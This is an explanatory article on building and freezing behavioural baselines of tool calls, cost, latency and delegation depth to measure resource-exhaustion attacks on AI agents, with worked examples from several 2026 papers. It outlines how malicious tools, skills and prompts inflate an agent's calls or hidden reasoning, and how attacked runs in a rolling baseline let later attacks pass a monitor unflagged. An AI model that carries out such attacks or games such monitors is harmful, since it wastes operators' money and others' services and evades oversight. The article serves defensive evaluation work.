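# Baseline distributions of AI agent behaviour and how to keep them fixed during an evaluation

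## What a behavioural baseline is and why an attack evaluation needs one

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it decides to stop. A behavioural baseline is the distribution of some measure of the agent's behaviour, such as the money it spends on a task, over a stated set of runs in which nobody is attacking it. Researchers need one because some attacks use up the agent's resources without changing its answers. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a paper on malicious tools, describes an attack that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the answers stayed correct. An evaluator who checked only the answers would miss this attack. To see the damage, the evaluator has to know what the agent would have spent without the attack, which takes more than one run to estimate.

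### One task from start to stop

In an invented example, a clerk asks an agent to check whether the company has paid invoice 4417 in full and to save a short reply to the supplier as a draft. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the clerk's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to outside software, in this case to search the ledger for 4417. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model.

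The ledger shows a payment for half the amount. The other half may be in a long bank statement, so the agent starts a sub-agent only to look for further payments to this supplier. The sub-agent opens the statement (one tool call), searches it (another) and reports a transfer on 14 March. The first agent saves the draft, bringing the total to four tool calls. It then writes a closing message with no further request, which the harness treats as the end.

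A run is everything from the clerk's request to the closing message. The trace is the timed record of the run. Here it would list seven model calls (four by the first agent, three by the sub-agent), four tool calls and one sub-agent. Delegation depth is the number of hand-overs between the first agent and the most deeply nested sub-agent. It is 1 in this run, but would be 0 if the first agent had read the statement itself and 2 if the sub-agent had started another helper. In this example, the run took 50 seconds and cost four cents.

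The next run of the same task may look different from this one. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so a second attempt may skip the sub-agent, or search the ledger twice under different spellings of the supplier's name. The ledger may also be slower during that run. An evaluator has to know how much runs ordinarily vary before attributing any difference to an attacker.

### Is a run with 60 tool calls abnormal?

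Suppose the clerk's manager finds a run with 60 tool calls in the log. The number alone settles very little. What the manager needs is a set of clean runs, meaning runs made under the same stated conditions without the attack, and the share of them that went at least as far:

S(x) = (clean runs with at least x tool calls) / (all clean runs)

In another invented example, the agent makes between 3 and 9 tool calls in most of its 500 clean runs of the invoice task, and 14 in the longest. S(60) is then zero, and a run with 60 calls is far outside the recorded range. When the same agent renames a function throughout a large body of code, its 500 clean runs range from 30 to 110 calls, and 45% of them have 60 or more, so a run with 60 calls is unremarkable for that task.

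A baseline is specific to an agent, including its harness and tools, as well as to a task or a stated mix of tasks. If the company replaces its ledger search with one that returns a single record per call, for example, 60 calls may be normal for the invoice. A general figure for "normal tool use by AI agents" would therefore be close to meaningless.

A small S(60) shows that a run is rare but doesn't prove that anyone attacked it, because a ledger outage can make a clean agent retry dozens of times. An attack also need not produce rare runs. One that pushed every invoice run from 4 calls to 8 would double the total load, yet each individual run would still look like an ordinary clean run. Detecting that attack would require comparing whole distributions.

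### What a success rate leaves out

Most evaluations of agents report a success rate, the share of runs whose result passes some check. This rate can stay the same even when the agent's behaviour changes greatly. In a small case from *OverServe* (2026), a study of resource attacks on agents that operate online business software, the agent had a short messaging task and access to a tool that reported on a background job. While the job was quiet, each of two runs took 5 tool calls, one of them a status check. While the job kept changing, each of two runs took 42 calls, 38 of them status checks, and continued until it reached the 40-turn limit. All four runs passed every task check.

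Two runs per condition are very few, and the quiet runs already included the added tool and prompt, so they are not clean runs as defined here. But the pattern does not look like a chance result from one setting. In *OverServe*'s test of Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, with another tool and prompt, the model made 5 calls in each of three quiet runs and 40 in every run under continuous updates. *Clawdrain* (2026), another paper on this family of attacks, observes that existing evaluations rarely separate resource consumption from task completion and correctness.

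Cost, latency, tool calls and delegation depth cover most of what the success rate doesn't measure. They often rise together, but it is worth recording all four because each can also change while the others stay the same.

Cost is what the operator pays for the run's model calls and any paid tools. It includes the charge for text that nobody reads. *Clawdrain* mentions an earlier attack, OverThink, that inflates the model's hidden reasoning rather than its visible output. A run under such an attack could have the usual number of tool calls, no extra sub-agents and a normal-looking answer, yet cost much more.

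Latency, the time from first input to stop, would probably rise in that case too, but it can also rise alone. A tool that takes two minutes to reply adds almost nothing to the bill, because the model produces no text while it waits. The clerk who needs the draft before a phone call still loses two minutes, and a customer waiting for an agent's answer may leave.

The count of tool calls shows repetition and the load on systems that other people run. Thirty-eight status checks may cost the agent's operator only a few cents, but whoever maintains the status service has to handle 38 requests when one would have been enough. If the service limits requests per hour, the agent may also use up an allowance it shares with other users.

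Delegation depth shows when work has moved out of the first agent's own record. If an attack makes the agent pass its job down through three layers of sub-agents, the first agent may make fewer tool calls than usual, and counting only those calls would suggest an improvement. Delegation also makes the work harder to trace afterwards. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports an example from a software company's security chief, in which AI activity lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if that agent ran several layers deep in another process.

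### Comparison group and alarm

People use baselines for two purposes, and advice that suits one can be bad for the other.

In an experiment, the baseline is the comparison group. The evaluator collects clean runs and attacked runs (those in which the attack is present, whether or not it has any effect) and estimates what the attack does from the difference between the two distributions. A monitor, by contrast, compares each run of a deployed agent with earlier runs and raises an alarm when it looks different.

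Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in September 2026, is a monitor. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and light machine-learning models pick outliers from an agent's logs, and further layers of analysis then examine those sessions and return a verdict. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an inventory agent that pages through an entire catalogue without an error or an explicit policy violation. The first layer flags the session because of the volume and repetition of the agent's calls.

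Both uses need data free of contamination, meaning attacked runs mistakenly included among the normal ones. Contamination can distort a threshold far out in the tail much more than an average, because a few attacked runs are diluted in the average but may make up most of the tail. Suppose 980 clean runs of the invoice task average 5 tool calls, with none above 14, and 20 attacked runs of 40 calls each are mixed in with them. The average of the thousand runs rises to 5.7, so an experimenter who divides 40 by that average reports a sevenfold increase instead of an eightfold one. For a monitor that flags every run above the 99th percentile of the same thousand, the threshold rises from at most 14 to 40, and the next attacked run of 40 calls passes without an alarm.

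Even perfectly clean runs mislead an experimenter if they differ from the attacked runs in anything besides the attack. Suppose the clean runs date from a quiet Sunday and the attacked runs from a Monday when the model provider's servers were busy. The difference in latency then includes the effect of congestion, so the estimate of the attack's effect can be too large or too small. The experimenter can't see this error in the result, because a sevenfold increase looks as plausible as an eightfold one. When a monitor performs badly, by contrast, its operator usually finds out through a surprising invoice or a queue of false alarms.

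Monitors also become outdated as the work they cover changes. Help Net Security reports an example about human users in healthcare, where an authorised person might open the organisation's systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A system that treats the return as suspicious flags someone who is doing their job. Operators therefore have good reason to prefer a rolling baseline, which they recompute from the most recent runs as new ones arrive. However, an attacker whose runs enter the data can influence what the next baseline treats as normal.

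An experimenter decides when the attack is present, so they can record clean runs before any attack exists in the system. This gives a frozen baseline, meaning that its runs, rules and thresholds stay as they were before the first attacked run. The operator of a live service mostly has past traffic, which may already contain attacks.

### How far practice has got

Many organisations that use agents do not seem to have a usable baseline of either kind. In a survey published on 5 November 2026 by Abnormal AI, a security company, 46% of security professionals said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reported them as unable to establish safe baselines. According to IT Brew, the survey sampled 525 cybersecurity professionals from organisations with more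 than 1,000 employees, and 43.6% had a difficult time defining normal agent behaviour. This second figure probably comes from a different question, perhaps one about obstacles, since Help Net Security lists difficulty in defining normal activity among the obstacles that respondents named most often.

Abnormal AI, the company behind the survey, announces it on its *News & Press* page alongside a product that detects risky or malicious agent behaviour in cloud environments. This doesn't prove the result is biased, but a company that sells monitoring benefits from the finding that firms cannot monitor agents.

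The answers are also hard to reconcile. Help Net Security reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at baselines for agents, which leaves only about one in seven between that group and those who said "not at all". Such a sharp split suggests that respondents had different things in mind, perhaps a single scheduled agent in one firm and hundreds of improvised ones in another. IT Brew reports that 87% of security teams said in the same survey that behavioural baselining in general was mostly or comprehensively in operation. Help Net Security's coverage figures partly explain this, since 76.2% keep baselines for user sign-ins but only about half keep them for AI agents. All these answers are respondents' opinions of their own employers, and nobody checked whether the baselines rated effective would catch anything.

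A second vendor, Salt Labs, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals about their agents. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that only 12.5% could consistently trace a complete path, from the first instruction through tools to the outcome, for all their agents. Salt also sells security for agents, so its figure calls for the same caution. But if the figure is even roughly right, most firms lack even the data needed to build a baseline. For example, they can't measure an agent's usual delegation depth if its sub-agents leave no connected trace.

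### The condition for a valid comparison

*Beyond Max Tokens* ends by calling for defences that use behavioural baselines to distinguish legitimate patterns of tool calls from maliciously inefficient ones. Whether a baseline can do this reliably depends on who or what can alter it. In an experiment, a comparison with the baseline is valid only if the attack and its results cannot influence what counts as normal.

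The attack itself can influence the baseline when its runs enter the data, as in the invoice example. Its results can also influence the baseline through the evaluator, even one acting in good faith. For example, an evaluator might find that an attack triples the cost, then notice that several clean runs were unusually expensive and drop them, which makes the increase fivefold. Those runs may have been faulty, but the evaluator looked for faults only after seeing a disappointing number, and is unlikely to have checked the cheap runs as carefully.

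Keeping a baseline fixed means that the attack and its results cannot influence it. The evaluator can still add clean runs made in the same weeks as the attacked ones, provided that the evaluator decided beforehand how to collect and use them. Models, tools and prices change, so a baseline that excluded all new data would go out of date. Protecting the baseline from the attack does not by itself make the comparison sound. For example, an attack launched today cannot affect clean runs made last spring with an older model, but those runs may be a poor basis for judging the model now in use.

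## Choosing the runs that count as normal

To measure how much an attack increases an agent's resource use, an evaluator divides resource use under attack by a reference amount. The result is the amplification factor, which papers on resource attacks tend to report in their abstracts. The evaluator has to choose both the reference amount and the reference population, the set of clean runs that represents normal behaviour, and either choice can change the factor by a large multiple.

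### Which tasks

Tasks vary widely in length, so the simplest way to keep those differences from skewing the comparison is to run the same tasks with and without the attack. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, each model received the same queries with an ordinary tool and with a malicious version of it, so a hard query raises both averages.

The kind of task still matters. The queries came from ToolBench and BFCL, two collections of test tasks for tool use, and were limited to those that need a single tool and a single user message. Clean runs of such tasks are short. On BFCL, the model Mistral-Large wrote an average of 87 tokens per query (tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). An attack that adds 50,000 tokens would multiply that average by more than 500. If a clean agent already wrote 40,000 tokens on a long coding task, the same addition would slightly more than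 double the total. An operator whose agents mostly do long jobs therefore learns little from an increase factor measured on short tasks.

The study also dropped a few queries on which the agent never called a tool in the clean condition. This rule seems defensible, because the attack can act only through a tool call and the rule depends only on clean behaviour. A rule that dropped the queries on which the attack had failed would raise the factor.

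Selection can also come from how the attacks are chosen. *OverServe* ranks candidate attacks by the amplification they achieve and then reruns the selected ones. This suits an evaluator who wants to know how bad the damage can get, but an operator can't use the results to estimate what an average attacked task would cost.

### Which version of the agent

Clean runs should use the same model version, harness, tools and limits as the attacked runs. Older runs from a different model version can distort the comparison, even though they cost nothing and often number in the thousands. For example, if the newer model calls fewer tools on the same task, comparing its attacked runs with the older model's clean runs hides part of any increase in tool calls that the attack causes.

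A model's name does not identify the exact version. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied attacks in which a tool's results keep adding to the bill after the tool call has ended. Their main dataset has 243 sessions (called runs here) from 11 model identifiers, grouped into six families. The archived records include the identifiers and token counts, but not the temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is), the maximum number of turns or the cache policy. Anyone adding clean runs to this dataset later could not be sure of reproducing the original conditions.

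Limits on a run should be chosen as carefully as the model. In an earlier study in *OverServe*, Qwen could take at most 50 turns on a text-merging task, and the attack raised its tool calls from 8 to 51, a factor of 6.38. With a limit of 100 turns and a different attack, the calls rose from 5.5 to 101, a factor of 18.36. The change of attack may explain some of the difference, but Qwen reached the limit both times, so each factor partly depends on the limit.

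### Benchmark tasks or production traffic

Benchmarks make it easy to collect clean runs. The evaluator can repeat a task as often as needed, check the result automatically and be confident that no outsider is attacking the test machine. But benchmark tasks may look nothing like the work the agent does for its users. Production traffic consists of that work, but it is unlabelled and its composition changes by the hour.

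*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these changes can be. It analyses a sample of 11.7 million model calls in 1.42 million tasks, drawn from two weeks of traffic on a large platform for general-purpose agents. It separates user-triggered tasks, which begin when a person interacts with the agent, from agent-triggered tasks, which begin automatically. These categories describe only how a task starts, and an agent may work alone for a long time on either kind.

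| | User-triggered | Agent-triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 64.17% | 35.83% |
| Model calls per task, median | 2 | 2 |
| Model calls per task, 90th percentile | 12 | 5 |
| Model calls per task, 99th percentile | 39 | 16 |
| Input tokens per model call, median | 52,000 | 27,400 |
| Time from start to end of activity, median | 21.1 s | 7.6 s |
| Commands as a share of tool calls | 48.7% | 81.5% |
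| Searches and reads as a share of tool calls | 32.4% | 8.4% |

People start most of their tasks during the working day, while automatic tasks are spread more evenly over 24 hours. The mix therefore shifts every evening, and the baseline shifts with it. If w is the share of user-triggered tasks, the share of all tasks with at least x model calls is

S(x) = w · S_user(x) + (1 − w) · S_agent(x)

S(x) changes with w even if neither kind of task changes. About 10% of user-triggered tasks take more than 12 model calls, because 12 is their 90th percentile. If 2% of agent-triggered tasks also do (an invented figure that fits the percentiles in the table), then 7.1% of all tasks exceed 12 calls at the platform's overall mix. If the user-triggered share were 20% at night and 85% at midday (also invented), the figures would be 3.6% and 8.8%. An evaluator who collected clean runs at night and attacked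 runs at midday would then find tasks this long more than twice as common under attack, even if the attack had no effect.

The median number of calls is two for both kinds of task, so it would not reveal the problem. Keeping a separate baseline for each kind is safer. An evaluator who needs a single number can choose w in advance and use the same value for the clean and the attacked runs.

The mix also depends on what the evaluator draws from the log. A session on this platform is a long-running conversation that may contain several tasks. The median session had only two model calls, but the largest 5% of sessions accounted for 56.1% of all calls. A random sample of sessions would therefore consist mostly of tiny ones, while a random sample of calls would come mostly from a few very large sessions. Scheduled work has a similar problem, since a job that runs every five minutes contributes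 288 runs a day and a daily report contributes one. Zheng and colleagues found that the median interval between repetitions was 30 minutes when they counted each group of recurring tasks once, but 5.5 minutes when they weighted the groups by their number of tasks.

A good compromise is probably to draw the tasks from production and run them in an isolated copy of the environment. The tasks are then realistic, and the evaluator knows which runs are clean. However, someone first has to remove private data and rebuild the state of the ledgers, mailboxes or code that the agent will touch.

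### All runs or only the successful ones

There is a case for leaving failed clean runs out of the baseline. An agent that gives up after one tool call uses few resources but hasn't done the job, so including its run makes the resource use of normal work look lower than it is. A broken test environment can also cause failures that have nothing to do with the agent.

The case for keeping them is stronger, in my invented example at least, which has 100 clean and 100 attacked runs:

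| | Successful runs | Failed runs | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 runs of 5 calls | 20 runs of 20 calls | 8 calls |
| Attacked | 40 runs of 5 calls | 60 runs of 100 calls | 62 calls |

With all runs included, the factor is 62/8, or about 7.8. If the evaluator compares only successful runs, the factor is 5/5, or 1, so the attack seems to have no effect because the filter has removed every run the attack damaged. If the evaluator filters only the clean runs, the factor rises to 62/5, or 12.4. The best estimate of the effect on the bill is 7.8, because the operator pays for failed runs too.

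Papers differ in which runs they keep. *Clawdrain* keeps failed and timed-out runs. *OverServe* keeps every run when it compares token use across attacks, including the eight of 24 runs in which a rival attack made the agent fail the task. But its main results require a baseline run that completed the task, so it reports no cost-increase factor for three of its four models on BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark. This requirement is reasonable if the claim is that costs rise while the answers stay correct, but it limits the results to tasks the agent could already do.

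The comparison should also include attacked runs in which the attack had no effect. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, with Llama-3.3-70B, at least half of the 11 attacked sessions stopped after the first model call, while the worst session processed 2,436.5 times the input of its first call. A result that excludes the sessions that stopped early measures the damage when the attack works, which is legitimate but needs to be labelled that way.

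### What clean and attacked runs must share

An attacked run often differs from an ordinary one in several ways at once. The agent may have an extra tool, a longer request and a busier system behind the tool. *OverServe* separates some of these differences by using three conditions:

- In the clean condition, the agent has its original task and tools, while updates continue in the background.
- In the quiet condition, the agent also has the added tool and prompt, but the background updates have finished.
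- In the churn condition, the agent has the same added tool and prompt, and the updates continue.

The paper then takes the median number of tool calls in each condition, C, and computes two ratios:

α₀ = C_churn / C_clean and α_q = C_churn / C_quiet

The first ratio isolates the effect of adding the tool and prompt while updates continue, because the clean runs also take place during updates. If they took place in a settled system, α₀ would also include any effect that a busy system has on the original task. The second ratio isolates the effect of the unfinished updates, because the tool and prompt are the same in both conditions.

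On the messaging task, Qwen made 4 calls in the clean run, 5 in quiet runs and 40 under churn. So α₀ is 40/4 = 10 and α_q is 40/5 = 8. The remaining factor of 5/4 is how much the tool and prompt increase the number of calls when there is nothing to wait for.

An evaluator who reported only α₀ would miss a difference between attacks. LoopTrap, an older attack that interferes with an agent's judgement of whether it has finished, also reached 40 calls on this task, so its α₀ is also 10. But it reached 40 in the quiet condition too, so its α_q is 1. A provider that tests new tools in a settled system would see the extra calls LoopTrap causes, but almost none of those caused by the newer attack.

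Two of the paper's controls are worth copying. In the comparison of attacks, the clean agent had an extra tool that does nothing, so that the clean and attacked runs had equally many tools. This matters for token counts because the model normally reads every available tool's description at each call. Another test replaced the attack's prompt with an unrelated request. The agent then made 27 calls instead of 4 in the quiet condition and never called the added tool, because it was searching its ordinary tools for a payroll function that did not exist. An extra request can therefore multiply tool calls even if the agent never calls a malicious tool. Clean runs with a harmless extra request would show how much of an increase comes from the extra request alone.

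The two groups can also be too similar. Zhang and colleagues ran 40 sessions, some attacked and some harmless, in which every agent had to complete four turns and four tool calls. The average attacked session cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the harmless ones. These ratios probably understate the attacks' effect, because much of the extra cost in their other experiments seems to come from extra turns. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the number of turns and the cost ratio had a correlation of 0.79. Fixing the number of turns removes that part of the effect, but the comparison can still show how much inflated tool results add to the cost of a session of a given length.

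A workable rule is to match normal runs to attacked runs on everything settled before the attack onset, the moment from which the attack can influence recorded behaviour. That includes the task, the model, the limits and the state of the background systems. The evaluator should let the runs differ in number of turns, context length and whether they succeed, since these are settled after the onset.

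### What to divide by

The largest factor in this literature does not involve any clean runs. Zhang and colleagues add up the input tokens of all model calls in a session and divide by the input tokens of the first:

factor = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁

Their maximum is 14,293×. A harmless session also scores above 1 on this measure, because the harness usually sends the earlier tool results back to the model with every new call. Suppose the first input has P tokens and each tool call returns T tokens. The first model call then reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, the third P + 2T, and the last of N calls reads P + (N − 1)T. The sum is

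total input = N·P + N(N − 1)T/2

In a session with no attack, where N = 10 calls, P = 2,000 and T = 500, the total is 20,000 + 22,500 = 42,500 tokens, and the factor is 42,500/2,000 = 21.25. Even if the tools returned nothing, the factor would be 10, because the model reads the original input ten times.

The factor also depends heavily on P. If the first input shrinks from 2,000 tokens to 200 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 24,500, but the factor rises to 122.5. If the first input grows to 10,000 tokens, the total rises to 122,500 and the factor falls to 12.25, so the session that processes the most text has the lowest factor. Zhang and colleagues started their attacked sessions with a trigger of only 2 to 10 tokens, though the harness may have added other text. Small first inputs therefore probably account for part of the very high factors.

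Harmless sessions on the same model make a better reference. Their median factor ranged from 1.0 to 55.1 across model families, and one harmless session on GPT-4o reached 208.7. The session with 14,293× ran on Mistral-Large, where the harmless median was 23.7, so it grew about 600 times as much as a typical harmless session. The median session under the same kind of attack had a factor of 4,336.6, about 180 times the harmless median. On Llama-3.3-70B, the median for this attack was 39.8, slightly below the harmless median of 42.3, so a reported "40×" would have been accurate but would not have indicated any increase over harmless sessions.

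The paper also gives costs in dollars, at the providers' listed prices. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.404 and the most expensive harmless one $0.025, a ratio of 136. That is about one hundredth of the headline factor, but the two measure different things. The factor measures how far a session's input grew from its own starting point, which is useful to someone deciding how much history a harness should send back. The dollar ratio measures how far an attack can raise the bill above an ordinary one, and it includes the model's output, which the factor leaves out.

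The dollar ratio compares the highest cost among 69 attacked sessions with the highest among only nine harmless ones, and a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme value. Using averages ($0.820 and $0.014) instead of maxima gives a ratio of about 59. Most of the sessions in the study had no listed price and are missing from both figures.

### Why the headline figures cannot be ranked

*Beyond Max Tokens* uses clean runs as its baseline. Its 658× figure is for Mistral-Large on BFCL, which averaged 57,255 output tokens per query under attack and 87 without it. The paper tested six models on two benchmarks, which gives twelve such pairs of averages. This is the largest factor of the twelve, but it comes from the lowest attacked average. The highest attacked average is 90,298, for Seed-32B on BFCL, where the factor is only 95 because the clean average was 950. Across BFCL, the attacked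 averages differ by a factor of about 1.6 and the clean ones by a factor of about 11, so the clean runs mostly determine how the models rank by relative token increase.

*Clawdrain* reports much smaller amplification for a similar attack, which uses a malicious skill (a package of instructions that users can install) for the agent software OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper for an amplification of 6–7×, while the revised version gives 2–16× for three models. The baseline is the median use of normal requests on the same model.

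Part of the gap probably comes from how many tokens a clean run uses. OpenClaw sends the model a long system prompt, workspace files and the instructions of every enabled skill at each call, so even a trivial request uses many input tokens. If an attack added 60,000 tokens to every run, it would multiply token use by 601 for a clean run of 100 tokens but by 7 for a clean run of 10,000, although the operator would pay for the same number of extra tokens in both cases.

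*OverServe* reports a maximum increase of 93.88× in API requests (requests to the interfaces of other software), not in tokens or dollars. Anthropic's Sonnet-5 went from 29 requests to 2,722.5 on a task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. For the selected AppWorld cases, the paper lists one baseline run and two attacked runs per task, so an unusually short baseline run could have inflated the figure considerably.

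| Source | Headline | Amount under attack | Reference amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293× | Input tokens in the most extreme session | Input tokens in the first call of that session |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | 658× | Average output tokens per query | Average in clean runs of the same queries |
| *OverServe* | 93.88× | API requests on one task, median of two runs | API requests in one baseline run |
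| *Clawdrain* | 2–16× | Median token use per run | Median for normal requests on the same model |

The order of the headline figures is therefore almost no guide to which attack is most dangerous, because the figures differ in what they count, what they divide by and whether they describe a typical run or an extreme one. Converting one into another requires the underlying runs. Authors can help by printing the attacked and clean amounts next to every factor, as *Beyond Max Tokens* does, so that readers can subtract them or choose another reference.

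Ranking the attacks would require the same tasks, agents and clean runs for each one. *OverServe* attempts this on a small scale, with four attacks, two models and two tasks. Under churn, its own attack used a median of 8.70 times the tokens of the matching clean run, LoopTrap used 4.97 times, and the other two used about 1.2 times. *OverServe* also recalculates the results counting re-sent text roughly once, to approximate what caching might save. The order stayed the same, but its own attack fell from 8.70 to 1.62 times and LoopTrap from 4.97 to 1.30. The comparison is not neutral, because *OverServe* had to adapt the rival attacks to its setting and did not give every method the same search budget.

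## Measuring cost and latency

The measured cost of an attack depends heavily on how the evaluator counts re-sent text, as the two token counts in *OverServe* showed. Latency is similarly hard to measure because a run's duration can include the agent's work, time in a queue at the model provider, and the wait for a person to approve the result. An evaluator has to decide what counts as cost and as time before collecting clean runs, and needs traces detailed enough to separate the parts.

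### What a trace contains

A trace consists of timed entries called spans. Each span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The outermost span covers the whole run and has no parent. For the invented invoice run, the first seven of the 13 spans could look like this:

| Span | Identifier | Parent | Start (s) | End (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
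| First agent | 1 | none | 0 | 50 |
| Model call | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ledger search | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Model call | 4 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Sub-agent | 5 | 1 | 10 | 36 |
| Model call | 6 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Opening the bank statement | 7 | 5 | 15 | 18 |

The parent column shows that spans 6 and 7 belong to the sub-agent. The evaluator calculates the sub-agent's cost by adding up the model and tool calls beneath span 5. If the sub-agent runs in another process and the harness doesn't pass on the parent's identifier, the sub-agent's spans form a separate trace and the run's total omits their cost. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on what agents spend and achieve, describes a tracing system called ClawTrace that uses these parent-child links to assign tokens and latency to model calls, tool calls and sub-agents.

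Each model-call span should also hold the usage counts that the provider returned with the response. These are better than counts from the saved text, because providers tokenize text differently and may charge for reasoning that the harness never receives. Some harnesses may also write a total on the agent's span, and adding it to the counts on the model-call spans would count the same tokens twice.

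OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for records of what software does, has conventions for naming these spans and counts. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single model calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. OpenTelemetry's field list has separate names for input tokens, output tokens, input tokens written to a provider's cache and input tokens read from it.

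The conventions are not finished. The old web page now holds only a notice (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*) pointing readers to a separate repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them in June 2026, still labelled them "Development", and had published no official release from the new repository by 21 August.

The standard fields for recording usage have changed repeatedly, so the version a harness follows can affect the baseline. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the provider field, 1.40 added cache counts, and 1.41 added reasoning tokens. A harness that follows version 1.39 therefore has no standard field for cached tokens. If the analysis program reads the missing field as zero, it will price the whole input as uncached. It is safest to record which version the harness follows, use that version for both clean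 and attacked runs, and save the provider's original usage record with the converted one.

### From tokens to dollars

Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. Input tokens cost less when the provider can reuse work from an earlier call, which happens often with agents. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that the median call by a coding agent at JetBrains, a software company, sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Much of such a long input repeats the previous call's input, so the provider can cache its work on the shared beginning for the next call to reuse.

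In its simplest form, the cost of a run is

cost = (U · p_U + C · p_C + O · p_O) / 1,000,000 + tool charges

where U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and each p is a price per million tokens. Tool charges cover paid searches, rented machines and anything else that a tool bills for.

In a hypothetical example, a run uses 1,000,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The prices per million tokens are $4 for uncached input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output.

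| | No caching | 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Cached input | $0.00 | $0.36 |
| Output | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total | $4.20 | $0.96 |

The token count is 1,010,000 in both columns, but the bill differs by a factor of more than four. An attack that stopped the cache from working could quadruple the bill, and an evaluator with a baseline only for total tokens would miss it. With only a dollar baseline, the evaluator would see the increase but couldn't tell it from a rise in prices. Tokens and dollars need separate baselines, and the token baseline should count each kind of token separately.

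Providers report input tokens differently in their usage records. Anthropic counts only the uncached tokens, while some other providers count the whole input and list the cached part within it. Suppose a provider that counts the whole input reports 100,000 input tokens, 90,000 of them from the cache. At the invented prices, the input cost 7.6 cents. A program that charges all 100,000 as uncached and then adds the charge for the 90,000 cached tokens would calculate 43.6 cents.

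Real providers may also charge for writing text to the cache. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) analysed 2,848 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which writing a token to the cache cost 1.25 times the ordinary input price and reading it back cost 0.1 times that price. If the provider in the invented example billed the 100,000 fresh tokens as cache writes at the same rate, they would cost $0.50 instead of $0.40, and the run would cost $1.06 instead of $0.96.

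In their data, cache writes made up 44.3% of the bill, cache reads 35.4%, output 10.4% and uncached input 1.3%. The average run read about 117,000 tokens from the cache, wrote about 12,000 to it and generated about 715. Charging cache reads and writes at the uncached input price would overstate their cost almost fivefold.

The formula did not account for the remaining 8.7% of the bill. The median gap per run was about 1% or less, so the error came from a minority of expensive runs. On Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the unexplained share grew from 11.0% to 18.3% as Weinberger and Hozez raised the model's reasoning setting, while the reported output stayed flat. They infer that the bill included hidden reasoning that the output count left out. On Sonnet 5, a larger model, the output count appears to have included this reasoning.

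This 8.7% gap is more serious than it looks for an attack evaluation, because OverThink, which inflates hidden reasoning, would raise exactly the part of the bill that the formula misses on such a model. The evaluator should therefore record both the billed and reconstructed amounts for each run, and compare the difference between them in clean and attacked runs.

### The cache is shared with other runs

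The share of input that comes from the cache depends on where calls are sent as well as on the agent. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, studied logs from several Microsoft 365 applications. In one of them, Deep Research, about 80% of the input came from the cache. A call reused 89% of its input on average when it went to the same deployment (one of several running copies of the model) as the previous call to that model, and 29% when it went to another deployment in the same region.

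At the invented prices, the run would cost $1.00 with 89% of its input cached and $3.16 with 29% cached. The real difference would be smaller, because a run rarely changes deployment at every call. But the provider controls the routing, and could plausibly spread calls across more deployments on a busy afternoon than on a quiet morning. If attacked runs cost more, an evaluator should check the cached share before attributing the difference to the attack.

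One run can also leave a warm cache for the next. Weinberger and Hozez ran four versions of the agent on each task, one after another, with a median gap of 10.8 seconds. The cache lasted five minutes, so every run after the first could in principle have reused text from the one before. They randomised the order and found no sign that it affected costs, though they could not rule the problem out. An attack evaluation that always makes the clean run first and the attacked run second is more at risk of bias, because any reuse would make the attack look cheaper than it is. The evaluator can randomise the order, let the cache expire between runs, or do both.

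Caching can also distort tool charges. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a search application in production where 27% of the distinct queries recurred and accounted for 67.3% of all search calls. If the operator stores and reuses search results, the first run of a task is charged for searches that later runs get free. Clean runs made first would then look more expensive than the attacked runs that follow.

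### A price table with a date

The same token counts give a different bill after a price change, so each dollar figure needs a dated price table. Liu and Li also want the model version and billing rules fixed. For the Claude Code bills, the formula left 33% of the typical bill unexplained when Weinberger and Hozez used an introductory price for Sonnet 5 instead of the standard one. It overestimated the typical bill by 23% to 33% when they assumed the price for a one-hour cache instead of a five-minute one. Both were real prices from the provider, but the provider had billed those runs differently.

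The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across benchmarks, is a useful example of large-scale cost recording. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. The project's harness logs every model call automatically and gives each benchmark task its own identifier, so researchers can add up the tokens and costs for each task. It calculates cost the same way for every provider, using prices as of 24 September 2025 that are easy to update.

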